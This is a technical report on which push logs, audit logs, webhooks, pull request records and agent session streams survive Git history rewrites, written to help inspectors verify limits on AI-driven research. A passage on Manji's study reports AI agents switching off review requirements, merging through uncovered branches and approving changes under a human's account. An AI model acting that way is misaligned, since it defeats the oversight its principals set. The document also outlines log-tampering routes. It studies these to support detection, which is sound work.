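# Server-side and third-party records that survive rewriting of a code repository's history

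## What rewriting Git history removes and what it leaves behind

Git is a version control system that records successive versions of code, along with who made each change and when. Developers call this record the code's history. Whoever controls the code can replace its history with a different one, and the new history may contain no sign that an earlier one existed. Other systems often keep traces of the earlier history, including the server that hosts the code, the machines that test it and the archives that copy it.

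Those traces matter to an inspector who has to check a limit on automated AI research. Suppose a lab has agreed to such a limit and opens its code to inspection. The history shows no sign of AI agents doing forbidden research, but the inspector must find out whether agents made such changes and somebody later removed them. Reading the history more closely won't settle this, so the inspector needs outside records, meaning any records about the code kept outside its current history. Leaving aside the right to see them, the inspector also needs to know what each kind can prove.

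### Commits, branches and pushes

A repository contains a project's files and their history, which is made up of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of every file at one moment. Git identifies a commit by a hash, a short string computed from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives an entirely different one. According to Git's documentation, a commit holds a hash of the complete set of files (the tree hash), the ID of the commit before it (its parent), an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. Git hashes all of this together to produce the commit ID, which is usually 40 characters long.

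A branch is a name that points to one commit, the branch's tip. Git shows a branch's history by following each commit to its parent, from the tip back to the first commit. The name moves forward with every new commit. A tag also names a commit, but developers use it to mark something fixed, such as a release, and normally don't move it.

Developers and AI agents usually work in their own copy of the repository and then push, which sends their new commits to a shared server and moves the branch there. Until the push, a commit exists on only one machine. If an agent discards a commit before pushing, the server never receives it, and most outside records of it are never created.

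A commit can't be edited in place, because changing its contents would change its ID. Rewriting history therefore means making new commits and moving the branch to them. *Rewriting History*, a chapter of the handbook *Pro Git*, describes the usual methods. A developer can amend the latest commit, to correct its message, for example. A rebase replays a series of commits and lets the developer reorder, alter or drop some of them, or combine several into one, which is called squashing. History filtering applies the same change to every commit in the repository. The chapter's example removes the file passwords.txt from every snapshot.

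At this point the server still has the old branch. According to Git's manual for the push command, Git by default refuses to move a server's branch unless the push only adds commits, meaning that the old tip is an ancestor of the new one. A force-push overrides this refusal and makes the branch point to a commit that does not descend from its previous tip. The tutorial *Git* (2023) shows the line that the developer then sees, which lists the old tip, the new tip, the branch name and the words "forced update". Overwritten commits are commits that were once on the branch but that no branch or tag now leads to. Someone who downloads the repository afresh does not get them.

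### Editing the middle one of three commits

Take a branch with three commits in a line. Commit A contains a training script. In B an AI agent adds a new training method to it. In C a colleague corrects a typing error in the instructions. If H stands for the hash function, and "details" for the names, times and message, then

- ID(A) = H(files at A, no parent, details of A)
- ID(B) = H(files at B, ID(A), details of B)
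- ID(C) = H(files at C, ID(B), details of C)

Somebody now edits B to take the agent's method out and force-pushes the result. With invented IDs, cut to four characters, the branch changes like this:

| Commit | ID before | ID after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7c1e | 7c1e | Nothing in it changed |
| B | 93fa | 41d0 | Its files changed |
| C | e582 | 0b6c | Its parent's ID changed, and its snapshot no longer includes the agent's method |

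Correcting one word in commit B's message, without changing any files, gives B a new ID. Its child, commit C, then gets a new ID too, because each commit stores its parent's ID. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "snowball effect". If a million commits followed B, all of them would get new IDs. Commit A, which comes before B, keeps its ID.

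Suppose that a test server ran its checks on the old C and logged the ID e582. The branch no longer contains that commit, which the inspector can discover by looking up the ID. Rapaport and colleagues applied much the same test to public code, using an archive that saves whole repositories at intervals. They counted a history as altered if at least one commit in an earlier snapshot was missing from a later one. Among the missing commits they then picked out the oldest, the "root cause" commits, since the IDs of later ones may have changed only because an earlier commit's ID did. An inspector with a long list of missing IDs would likewise want to ask about B before C, but would need the times in the outside records to put them in order, because IDs alone do not show which commit came first. The archive misses commits that somebody pushes and overwrites between two of its visits, as does any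 outside record that captures the repository only now and then.

An ordinary rebase keeps each commit's author time but sets a new committer time, so a long run of commits with scattered author times and nearly identical committer times suggests a rewrite. But both times are only text inside the commit, and whoever rewrites the history can set them to anything.

### What an old ID proves

If the lab produces a commit when the inspector asks about e582, the inspector can hash it and compare the result with that ID. A match shows that the commit is identical to the one the test server logged. The inspector can then also check the old B, whose ID is recorded in the old C, and A, whose ID is recorded in B. As Chacon (2026) explains in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, hashing the latest commit in effect hashes all the files and commits that came before it. So one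 ID from shortly before a rewrite is enough to check everything the lab hands over from the earlier history.

Nobody can feasibly construct a commit to fit a given ID. A forger can write 40 random characters into a log, but no content matching them will ever turn up. However, a forger can easily write a real commit today, date it last year and compute a valid ID for it. The hash doesn't protect against this, so evidence of the time has to come from the outside record. That evidence is only as reliable as the record's holder, the party that stores the record and can delete it or hand it over.

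Git has always used a hash function called SHA-1, which has a known weakness. In 2017 and 2020, researchers published ways of making two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Chacon estimates that this now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. The attacker makes both files together, shows one and later swaps in the other. The method cannot produce a match for a file that already exists, so a lab could use it only by preparing a harmless file with the same hash before committing the real one. Chacon thinks the danger is slight for ordinary projects. An inspector has somewhat more reason to care if the lab is rich and was warned in advance, but this would be an elaborate way to hide a change.

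Shortened IDs are a more practical worry. Git's tools often print only the first seven characters of a commit's ID, and logs that copy their output contain only those seven. Seven characters allow about 268 million combinations. An ordinary computer can try that many small variations of a harmless commit's message until its ID begins with the same seven characters, so only the full ID ties the lab to one particular commit.

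Even a full ID does not reveal what the commit contained. The inspector cannot tell from e582 alone whether the commit added a new training method or corrected a typo. Someone who suspects the exact content can test the guess by hashing it, but they would have to get every character right, including the commit message, and match the timestamps to the second.

### How long the old commits last

Moving a branch deletes nothing at first. The old B and C stay on the disk but become unreachable, meaning no path leads to them from any branch or tag. Git's clean-up process, garbage collection, deletes unreachable data after a grace period.

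On the machine where history was rewritten, a local log called the reflog delays the deletion of old commits. It lists the commits that each branch has pointed to, with a time and a short message for each. Git keeps any commit that the reflog still lists. Git's manual for the clean-up command says that, by default, reflog entries last 90 days, or 30 if the commit is no longer part of the branch. Unreachable data that no reflog protects lasts two weeks by default. An overwritten commit therefore tends to survive for about a month on that machine, and longer in a quiet repository, because automatic clean-up starts only after enough clutter has built up. The owner can set each period to "now" or "never".

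Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, another chapter of the handbook, shows that dropped commits survive in the meantime. In its example, a branch is moved back by two commits, and both are recovered by finding the lost ID in the reflog and pointing a new branch at it. Even after the new branch and the reflog are deleted, an integrity check still lists the lost commit. The chapter's passage on oversized files gives the few commands that delete such leftovers permanently.

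Servers delete unreachable data on their own schedules. GitHub wrote in *Scaling Git's garbage collection* that it normally removed no unreachable data, with exceptions for such things as leaked passwords. A lab that runs its own server can do the same or delete the data immediately.

### Records of IDs and copies of content

An ID-only record is an outside record that identifies a commit, usually with a time and an account, but holds none of its content. The test server's log entry and a line in a reflog are both examples. A content copy holds the commit's files or changes, as would a colleague's download of the repository or a backup from the week before the rewrite.

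ID-only records take up very little space, and many systems write them as a by-product of other work. They let the inspector show that a particular commit is missing and roughly when it was in use. If the lab has deleted the content and nobody else has a copy, the inquiry may end there, without establishing how much is missing. A content copy can show what the agents did, but it may be weak evidence of when they did it. For example, a former employee who comes forward with a copy of the old C could have made it up last week and backdated it. If its hash matches the ID that the test server logged on that Tuesday, the commit existed by then, provided the log is sound.

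### Ordinary reasons for a missing commit

Most rewriting is routine tidying. The handbook encourages developers to put their commits in order before sharing them, and people also rewrite history to remove passwords committed by mistake. Rapaport and colleagues found alterations in only about 1 percent of public repositories, and roughly half of these followed known practices, such as cleaning up a proposed change before others merge it. The other half is unexplained but not necessarily suspect, and public repositories may not reflect what happens inside a lab.

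A lab that relies on AI coding agents will probably rewrite history more often. Agents increasingly create branches and rebase code at machine speed, according to *Git 2.56 Takes Aim at Messy Merges, Slow Diffs and Branch Sprawl* (Smith, 2026). Git's developers are also making history easier to rewrite. A recent command, `git history`, can amend a change into an older commit (GitLab, *What's new in Git 2.55.0?*, 2026). A later version can drop a commit (Nayak, *What's new in Git 2.56.0?*, 2026), and a preview release can squash a whole range of commits (Nesbitt, *This Week in Source Control*, 2026). Such a lab could plausibly have thousands of overwritten commits.

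Old IDs can also stop matching when nobody has removed anything. Git 3.0, the upcoming major version, will use a stronger hash function, SHA-256, for new repositories by default, according to Git's list of planned changes. Existing repositories can be converted too, and under Git's transition plan, conversion gives every commit and file a new ID. An inspector who had only the old IDs would then need a table matching them to the new ones.

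A missing commit therefore doesn't prove concealment, but the inspector can ask the lab what it contained and why somebody replaced it. If the lab still has the old C, it can hand it over. The inspector can then confirm from the hash that it is the right commit and check whether it contained the agent's training method.

Several kinds of record can outlive a rewrite. The hosting server may keep a record of each push, with the branch's old and new tips, and an audit log of each account's actions. Pull requests, the pages where colleagues review a proposed change, refer to commits by ID. Build systems, experiment trackers and package registries can record which commit they tested, ran or published. Forks (copies of a repository under another account), archives, backups and data not deleted from the server may hold the content itself. A lab can also deposit hashes of its records with an outside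 party in advance, so that others can detect later changes to them.

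## Push records and audit logs on the code-hosting server

Every push goes through the server that hosts the repository, so an inspector would look there first for signs of a rewrite. Each push record gives the account that pushed, the time, and the branch's old and new tips. The server's audit log covers a whole company's use of the server, including who changed a setting, added a user, or downloaded a repository.

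GitHub, the most widely used host, holds the logs for its cloud service. It also sells GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, so a lab that uses it holds the logs itself.

### The fields of a push record

Whoever pushes, whether a person or an agent, decides part of what the server logs. The server fills in the rest.

| Field | Who determines it | What the pusher can still do |
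|---|---|---|
| Branch | The pusher names it and the server moves it | Pick another branch, but not misreport which one moved |
| Old tip | The server, from where the branch pointed before | Nothing |
| New tip | The pusher picks the commit | Pick any commit, but its ID has to match its contents |
| Account | The server, from the credential | Use somebody else's credential |
| Credential (a key or access token) | The pusher picks one and the server checks it | Share it with others |
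| Network address | The server, from the connection | Connect through another machine |
| Client program | The pusher's own software | Put in any text |
| Server time | The server's clock | Nothing, unless the pusher also runs the server |

A push record is better evidence than the names and dates inside the commits. If an agent pushes a commit with a human colleague's name and a date from last March, the push record still shows the agent's account and the actual date of the push.

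GitHub spreads these fields over several records. One is a webhook, a message that the server automatically sends to another computer when an event such as a push occurs. According to GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads*, the message for a push contains the branch, both tips and the account. It also shows whether the push created the branch, deleted it or was forced, and lists up to 2,048 of the commits that the push added. If an agent pushes ten commits at once, the list identifies all ten, while the two tips alone would identify only the last. The message doesn't include the credential, the network address or a separate field for the time of the push, so the receiving computer should log when each message arrives.

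Enterprise Server also has a push log, which site administrators can open. GitHub's *Viewing push logs* lists the same basic contents, plus the network address, the protocol and the client program.

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise*, the audit log's entry for a push contains the repository, the account, the time, the client program, the protocol, the type of access and a hash of the access token. The hash keeps the token secret but still lets an inspector group all pushes made with the same one. The network address is optional, according to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*. The documented fields don't include the branch, its old tip or its new tip, so an entry can prove that an account pushed something to a repository at 08:05 on Tuesday, but not that the push removed anything. To link the tips to the token, an inspector has to pair each webhook message with an audit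 entry for the same repository and account at about the same time.

### Finding forced pushes and missing entries

Suppose the server has logged three pushes to one branch, with letters standing for commit IDs. Commit B adds an agent's training method. Commit C replaces B and omits the method, so its parent is A.

| Entry | Server time | Account | Old tip | New tip | Parent of the new tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
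| 1 | Monday 09:10 | dana | none | A | none |
| 2 | Monday 14:30 | agent-7 | A | B | A |
| 3 | Tuesday 08:05 | dana | B | C | A |

The last column comes from the commits themselves, not from the log.

To test whether a push was forced, the inspector starts at the new tip and follows each commit to its parent, looking for the old tip. In entry 2 the path leads from B to A, the old tip, so the push only added to the branch. In entry 3 the path leads from C to A and ends without reaching B, so Dana's push was forced and overwrote B. The inspector now knows the ID of the overwritten commit, which account replaced it and when.

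This works even if the lab has deleted B, because the inspector only needs C and its ancestors. But if the lab later overwrote and deleted C too, the inspector can't trace those ancestors and has to rely on the server's own record of whether the push was forced, which GitHub includes in both the webhook message and the push log. GitHub's documentation describes the webhook's `forced` field only as whether the push was a force push. But Git doesn't send the server any indication that a developer used the force option, so the server has to work this out from the commits, much as the inspector would.

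The other test checks for missing entries. A branch doesn't move between pushes, so each entry's old tip should match the previous entry's new tip. If somebody deletes entry 2, the entry before the gap ends at A, but the one after it starts at B. This mismatch shows that an entry is missing and reveals B's ID. The newest entry has no later entry to check against, so the inspector should compare its new tip with the branch's current tip.

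A more careful forger would delete entry 2 and also change the old tip in entry 3 from B to A. The log would then run from nothing to A and from A to C, and both tests would pass because A is C's parent. The inspector can catch this only with a second copy of the log out of the forger's reach, such as webhook messages delivered to an outside computer, or with hashes of the log that the lab deposited elsewhere in advance.

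Someone can also replace a branch without a force push by deleting it and creating a new one with the same name. This produces one entry from B to nothing and another from nothing to C. GitHub sends a webhook message for the deletion too, so the inspector can join the two entries and treat them as a single push from B to C. The developers of build2, a set of tools for building C++ programs, found by testing that GitHub writes a missing old tip as forty zeros, which a careless script could mistake for a real commit.

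Some gaps in push records have ordinary causes. GitHub creates no push event when someone pushes more than 5,000 branches at once, and none for tags when someone pushes more than three tags at once. Merging a proposed change on the website also moves a branch, so a log that left out merges would have gaps. GitHub's activity view, which shows a repository's merges, force-pushes and branch changes as well as ordinary pushes, could help explain such gaps.

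An administrator could also turn off the webhook before a rewrite and turn it back on afterwards. The audit log has separate entries for deleting a webhook, turning it on or off, changing its destination and changing which events it covers. An inspector who finds a period with no webhook messages should look for one of these entries just before it.

### Retention and streaming on GitHub's cloud service

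The webhook entries last much longer than the push entries. GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* gives a retention period of 180 days for most events but only seven days for Git events, which are pushes, clones (downloads of a whole repository) and fetches (downloads of new changes). An inspector who came every three months and relied on this log alone would find only the last week of pushes.

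A lab can avoid this by streaming the log, which means having GitHub continuously copy new entries to storage that the lab chooses. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, a stream includes both audit events and Git events from the whole company account, and the company can keep them for as long as it likes. The stream starts when the company switches it on and includes nothing from before. It also doesn't add the missing fields. To keep a history of branch tips, the lab would have to store the webhook messages as well. (For public repositories, outside archives of GitHub's events may have copies.)

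The company's account owners can pause a stream at any time. GitHub holds back the last seven days of entries and delivers them when the stream resumes, but only if the pause was short enough:

| Length of pause | What the stream loses |
|---|---|
| 1 week | Nothing |
| 2 weeks | The first week |
| 20 days | The first 13 days |
| 3 weeks or more | Everything during the pause |

As the last row shows, after a three-week pause GitHub no longer delivers even the most recent seven days of entries, and the stream restarts from the moment it resumes. Shorter pauses can also lose entries if the receiving service limits how old they can be. Datadog, a monitoring service, accepts only entries from the past 18 hours, so pausing a stream for a weekend can lose some. GitHub also checks each stream daily and emails the owners if its settings are wrong. They then have six days to fix the problem before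 they risk losing entries.

A lab that wanted to hide some pushes could therefore pause the stream for three weeks and call it maintenance. The gap would be conspicuous because it would cover every repository in the company, and the inspector would surely ask about it. But by then, GitHub would also have deleted the Git events from the first two weeks.

It would be better for an inspector to receive a copy of the stream from the start. GitHub is testing a feature that streams to several destinations at once, and its description does not rule out a lab making one of them a storage account that the inspector controls. The lab could still pause that stream, but the inspector would notice within hours that entries had stopped arriving. Extra entries would be less worrying than missing ones, because GitHub warns that it sometimes delivers the same event twice, and the inspector can remove duplicates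 by checking each entry's ID.

### Self-hosted servers and other hosts

A lab that runs GitHub Enterprise Server controls what its audit log records and how long the server keeps the entries. By default, the server keeps audit logs indefinitely, according to GitHub's *About audit logs*. The owner can set a shorter retention period, and the server then permanently removes older entries from the disk, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*. The owner can also choose whether the log includes Git events.

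The option to log Git events appears only after the owner has chosen a retention period other than "infinite", so a lab can't log pushes in the audit log and also keep that log on the server forever. To keep the entries permanently, it would have to copy them elsewhere before they expire. An inspector who finds a limited retention period shouldn't read much into that alone, since the lab may have needed it to log pushes at all, though a period of a few weeks would be harder to explain.

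The push log on Enterprise Server is separate and has the fields that both tests need. However, older GitHub instructions show an administrator opening it as a file in the repository's folder on the server. Someone with that access could presumably also edit it and make the change to entry 3 described above. The inspector would have to rely on the lab's word unless someone else had received a copy before any edit.

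Other hosts log similar facts, and only some of their records include the tips. GitLab, which companies can also run themselves, can stream an audit event whenever a signed-in user pushes, pulls or clones. The example download event in GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* gives the project, the network address, the protocol, the type of operation and the number of bytes sent and received. The byte counts can distinguish a download of one small change from a download of the whole repository. The event's operation details do not include the tips, but GitLab's push webhooks do.

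Gerrit, a code review server that began at Google, can emit an event each time a branch moves, giving the branch, its old and new tips, and the account. Soft Serve, a small self-hosted Git server, does something similar. Charmbracelet's *push.go*, part of its source code, defines a push message with the branch and the commits before and after. An inspector can run both tests on messages from any of these hosts if someone has saved them.

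### AI agents and shared accounts

When an agent did the work, the inspector will also want to know which agent it was and who started it. GitHub has begun to log this. Its *Audit log events for agents* describes three fields, which mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the agent's session and name the person who initiated the event. These entries are kept for 180 days. If an agent opens a pull request, for example, the inspector can trace it to a session and a person. However, the documented fields for pushes don't include the agent mark or the session, so an agent's push may look like any other push from the same account.

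AI agent sessions were hard to preserve until recently. In February 2026, GitHub removed a 1,000-record limit and began showing companies all their cloud agent sessions from the previous 24 hours, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026). GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a preview, launched in July, that lets some business customers stream the prompts, responses and tool calls of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Tool calls are an agent's requests to take actions such as running a command or editing a file. The stream covers Copilot in a developer's own editor as well as on GitHub's servers. Customers who don't set up a stream can download only the last 48 hours of sessions.

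If an agent discards a new training method before pushing it, no push record will contain the method, but the session stream may contain the request for it and much of the code that the agent wrote. The stream may also contain part of the content of an overwritten commit. GitHub cuts off any record at 1 MB and marks it as shortened, so the stream isn't a full copy. The documented fields also include no commit ID, so an inspector would have to match sessions to commits by user, time and the text itself.

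The stream covers only Copilot, though. A frontier lab probably runs most of its agents on its own models and software, so their prompts would never pass through GitHub. For those agents, GitHub would have little more than the ordinary records of their pushes.

On every host, shared accounts make it hard to trace an action to whoever took it. If 500 agents push through one account called research-bot, the log can show that research-bot overwrote B, but any of the agents could have done it, or an engineer who knew the token. GitLab's example has the same problem. It lists the author of the download as a deploy key, a credential that gives a machine access to a project, rather than a person.

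Separate credentials would help more than separate account names. If each agent session gets its own token, GitHub's hash of the token distinguishes the sessions even under a shared account. The lab would also have to keep a list of which session had which token, and the inspector would need a copy before any dispute arose, because the lab could rewrite the list later. Network addresses might narrow a push down to one machine, but hundreds of agents can run on it.

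### Server logs in Waymo v. Uber

A lawsuit between two developers of self-driving cars shows what server logs can establish after somebody wipes the computer involved. Waymo, which began as a project at Google, accused Uber of using files that Waymo engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken with him. Waymo kept its hardware designs in Subversion, an older version control system in which engineers download files from a central server that holds the history.

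In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, Judge Alsup (2017) recounted that on December 11, 2015, Levandowski installed the software he needed on a work laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files, totaling 9.7 gigabytes. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. On December 18 he installed a new operating system, which wiped the laptop. He resigned in late January, and Gary Brown, a forensic engineer at Google, discovered the downloads around October 2016.

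Wiping the laptop did not affect the records Google kept elsewhere. In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech*, Brown explained that Google's logs could identify the device and the activity, such as downloading files from a secure repository. Alsup called the evidence of the download compelling. The later criminal indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019), had 33 counts, each for one named file with a date and a source. Twenty-six of the files came from the Subversion server on December 11.

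It was much harder to show why Levandowski had downloaded the files and what became of them. Courthouse News reported that at the 2018 trial, Uber's lawyers confronted Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who had designed the server, with his earlier remarks to Waymo's lawyers. He had told them that everyone on the hardware team downloaded the full repository and that the activity had not alarmed him. Uber argued that Levandowski had simply logged on and received everything automatically. In 2017, Alsup had noted that Waymo had traced few of its claimed secrets into Uber's technology and that searches of Uber's servers had so far found none of the files.

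The log of a forced push can show that dana's account replaced B on Tuesday morning, but it doesn't show why, and dana may have been removing a password.

The case also depended on Google keeping its logs long enough. Brown found the downloads about ten months after they happened. Under its current retention periods, GitHub's cloud service would have deleted the download entries after a week and the rest of that December's audit log by the summer. It also helped Waymo that Google held the logs, because Levandowski could wipe the laptop but not the logs, and Google wanted the evidence found. A lab under inspection may control both the repository and the logs, and if it has broken the agreement, it won't want the inspector to find the evidence.

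Download logs can also help the inspector find a surviving copy of B. If the audit log shows that a colleague cloned the repository on Monday evening, after the agent's push and before dana's, that colleague's computer may still have it.

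## Pull requests and code review records

Many teams let a change onto the main branch only after a colleague has reviewed it. On GitHub, the author opens a pull request, which proposes merging one branch into another. Colleagues comment on the changed lines and approve the change or ask for a new version. The commits are in the Git repository, but GitHub keeps the comments, approvals and list of events in its own database, so rewriting the repository's history doesn't alter them.

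Review records can also reveal work that never reached the main branch. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden training method and a colleague has it removed before the merge. Nobody needs to force-push the main branch, so its push records look normal. The pull request may still show the method, the agent's explanation of it and the colleague's objection.

### What GitHub stores for a pull request

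GitHub stores a pull request's proposed commits under a hidden reference, such as `refs/pull/41/head` for pull request 41. The reference points to a commit as a branch does, but isn't listed among the branches. According to GitHub's *Checking out pull requests locally*, developers can use it to download the commits even if the author has deleted the fork they came from. Developers can't push to the reference, so if somebody rewrites every branch and tag and force-pushes them all, it still points to the old commits, and clean-up doesn't delete them.

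However, the hidden reference follows the latest version of the pull request, so it no longer leads to the old version after the author force-pushes a new one to the proposed branch. The inspector then needs the timeline, the list of events on the pull request's page. GitHub's *Force push timeline event* (2018) announced an entry for each force-push, with a link comparing the old and new commits. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists the entry's fields, which include the account, the time, and the commits before and after. A similar entry exists for a force-push to the branch that the pull request would merge into, so rewriting the main branch may leave traces in any pull request open at the time.

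The inspector should check which of GitHub's two programming interfaces the lab uses to export the timeline, because only GraphQL gives the commit IDs from both before and after a force-push. The interface described in GitHub's *Issue event types* lists just one commit ID.

Comments on a line of code also identify a commit. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments* shows that each comment has an account, a time, a file and line, the ID of the commit the reviewer originally commented on, and an excerpt of the change around that line. The excerpt can preserve a few lines of a version that no longer exists anywhere else.

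*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an approval as consisting of an account, a commit, a state and a time. Some teams set GitHub to dismiss an approval when the author pushes new commits, but the dismissed approval stays in the record, so the inspector can see which version the reviewer had accepted. Test results also belong to a particular commit. GitHub's interface returns only the latest run of each test by default, so the inspector has to request all runs to see whether an earlier one failed.

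The timeline's entry for the merge records the account, the time, the branch and the resulting commit. It has no field for the merge method, but the inspector can usually infer it from the commit. An ordinary merge creates a commit with two parents and keeps all the proposed commits in the history, while a squash merge combines them into one new commit with a single parent.

### One change, revised twice and squashed

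In this example, V1, V2 and V3 are the IDs of three versions of an agent's change, and S is the commit that ends up on the main branch.

| Time | Event | Account | Commit ID in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Opens pull request 41, which includes a new training method | agent-7 | V1 |
| 10:20 | Comments on the method: "We can't do this, take it out" | dana | V1 |
| 10:26 | Force-pushes a version without the method | agent-7 | V1 and V2 |
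| 11:40 | Asks for a test | dana | V2 |
| 11:44 | Pushes one more commit, which adds the test | agent-7 | V3 |
| 12:15 | Approves | dana | V3 |
| 12:16 | Squashes and merges | dana | S |

The main branch gains only the squashed commit, S, which contains no trace of the training method. By default, GitHub puts the pull request's number at the end of a squashed commit's title, here "(#41)", so the inspector can use the number to find the review.

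There, the hidden reference leads to V3 and its parent, V2, but not to V1. The force-push entry and Dana's first comment both contain V1's ID, and the comment also includes a few lines of the method. To see the rest of the code, the inspector needs V1 itself, which the server may still have if nobody has removed it.

If the agent had removed the method by adding a commit on top of V1, the hidden reference would also lead to V1. Squashing would still have kept the method out of the main branch, and no branch would have needed a force-push.

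The inspector can also check whether Dana merged what she approved. If the main branch hadn't moved since the agent started, S and V3 should have the same tree hash. If it had moved, the hashes will differ even if she merged what she approved, so the inspector has to compare the changes instead.

Squashing is too common to be suspicious. In *The Ground Is Shifting*, Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) found that among public GitHub projects with over 1,000 commits, the share that use squashing rose from 18 percent in 2016 to 39 percent in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because projects can change the title format the researchers searched for. In eight large public projects that squash at least some pull requests, between 35 and 65 percent of merged pull requests had more than one commit, and one pull request had 9,187.

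Merging by rebase can also separate a review from its commits, because it gives every commit a new ID. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) describes two commits that had received review comments but were no longer accessible through the pull request. Anyone studying the review had to recover the original commits first.

### Gerrit and Phabricator

The review server Gerrit preserves old versions more reliably. Each version, called a patch set, has a number and its own hidden reference. In Gerrit's *NoteDb Backend*, the versions of change 12345 are at `refs/changes/45/12345/1`, `/2`, and so on. V1 would therefore stay reachable after V2 replaced it, and ordinary clean-up wouldn't delete it. According to Gerrit's *Patch Sets*, only the latest patch set goes onto the branch, so the main branch would look much as it does after squashing. Gerrit links the versions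 by a label called a Change-Id. Developers can copy that label to a completely new commit, so two patch sets of one change may have little in common.

Gerrit also stores comments and votes in Git, as a series of commits under another hidden reference. Each commit contains its parent's ID, as code commits do. An inspector who recorded the latest ID on one visit could therefore tell on the next whether somebody had altered the older reviews. Without an earlier ID, the inspector can't rule out alteration, because these references "may be rewritten", according to Gerrit's documentation.

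Phabricator, a review system that began at Facebook, stores proposed changes outside Git. The author uploads a diff, which lists the added and removed lines, and Phabricator saves each new version in its own database, so cleaning up the Git repository doesn't affect it. A diff alone isn't enough to recompute a commit ID, but the inspector can compute a patch ID, a hash of the change itself, and look for a commit with the same patch ID. If none matches, the change probably never reached the repository in that form.

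### Identifying an agent's work

An inspector can easily identify agents that open pull requests from their own bot accounts, as Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules do, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and usually Cursor use the developer's account instead, so the inspector has to look for other marks, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, a branch name that starts with "codex/", or a link to the agent's page on its maker's website. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used bot accounts and standard text of this kind to identify about 2.8 million pull requests by agents. If a link leads to a saved session, the inspector may be able to read what somebody asked the agent to do.

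But developers can remove these marks, and agents often don't add them. Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, studied the 786 pull requests that the company merged over twelve weeks in 2026. Only 229 had an explicit agent mark. Another 428 had no mark but came from Manji's account, through which many Claude Code sessions worked in parallel. Session transcripts survived for the period covering 342 of these, and they showed that an agent had opened at least 330. An inspector who relied on the marks would have missed almost two-thirds of the pull requests that Manji attributes to agents.

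Approvals had the same problem. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. In the last three weeks of the study, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, and agent sessions submitted all of the approvals. GitHub recorded them as ordinary approvals by Manji. Some passed on Manji's decision and others were the agent's own, but nobody had noted which. This couldn't be determined even from the transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days.

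This study covers one small company and was done by the person whose account the agents used. But GitHub would record such approvals the same way at a large lab. Dana's approval of V3 proves only that somebody or something with access to her account approved it, so the inspector would have to ask Dana whether she read it.

When the marks are missing, timing can help show whether an agent wrote a revision. In the example, agent-7 submitted a new version six minutes after Dana's comment. The server set both timestamps, so the author couldn't backdate them. If the new version had changed 2,000 lines, a person could hardly have written it in six minutes. A slow revision is much weaker evidence that a person wrote it, because an agent may have waited hours for somebody to start it.

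Researchers have also trained models to recognize agents by their habits. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) did this with 33,580 pull requests from five well-known agents, and *AgenTag* (2026) found that an agent is easier to identify from how it describes a change than from the code. An inspector would probably need samples of work from a lab's internal agents to use such a method on them, and even then a match would be a reason to ask questions rather than proof.

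### Changes without a review

A commit pushed straight to the main branch has no pull request to inspect. Manji looked for such commits by comparing the main branch with the list of merged pull requests, and found seven that had bypassed review, all in the repository's first two days. An inspector can run the same comparison and should ask about any direct push after the setup period.

Manji also checked whether each merged version had an approval and a passing test before the merge. In the last three weeks, 24 merges failed this check. In some cases, agents had switched off the review requirement for a single merge. In another, an agent took under a minute to merge a chain of pull requests through branches the requirement didn't cover. The check took about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a program could repeat it regularly. Manji says Anthropic reports merging over 30,000 changes a day,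 so a frontier lab would need to automate regular checks.

A bigger gap is that pull request records don't cover work nobody proposes to merge. An agent can run an experiment from its own branch and then delete the branch without opening a pull request. For that work, the inspector has to look for traces in the push records or in the systems that ran the experiment.

### Deleted reviews and notification copies

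Accounts with write access to pull requests can edit or delete review comments. GitHub's audit log has recorded such changes since 2021, according to *Pull request events now included in the audit log* (GitHub, 2021), so the inspector may find that a comment was deleted even if its text is lost.

Since July 2026, repository administrators have also been able to hide a whole pull request by archiving it (GitHub, *Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). Only administrators can then see it, and everyone else gets a "not found" error. Administrators can undo this, so an inspector should ask for administrator access and search for archived pull requests.

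Permanent deletion is harder on GitHub's cloud service than on a lab's own server. *Did you completely remove secrets from git repository?*, a developer's blog post, explains that even a repository's owner can't delete a pull request. On a self-hosted server, the site administrator can delete a pull request or remove only its link to the commits, which leaves the author, time and comments. The administrator can then run a clean-up to delete the commits. On the cloud service, the lab has to ask GitHub's support staff, and GitHub agrees only if the data is sensitive and replacing the exposed passwords or keys wouldn't remove the risk. A lab that wanted to hide a training method would have to mislead GitHub about why it wanted the deletion.

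Deleting a change that reached the main branch can visibly damage pull request records. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the diff view stops working for the pull request that introduced the sensitive data and for every later one that built on it. If the change is a year old, that could be thousands of pull requests.

Removing pull request 41 would be much less noticeable, because V1 never reached the main branch and no later work depends on it. But the title of S would still end in "(#41)". The inspector would also find a gap between 40 and 42, because pull requests and issues (GitHub's pages for bug reports and tasks) share one series of numbers. A deleted issue can leave a gap too, but here the title of S shows that number 41 was a pull request.

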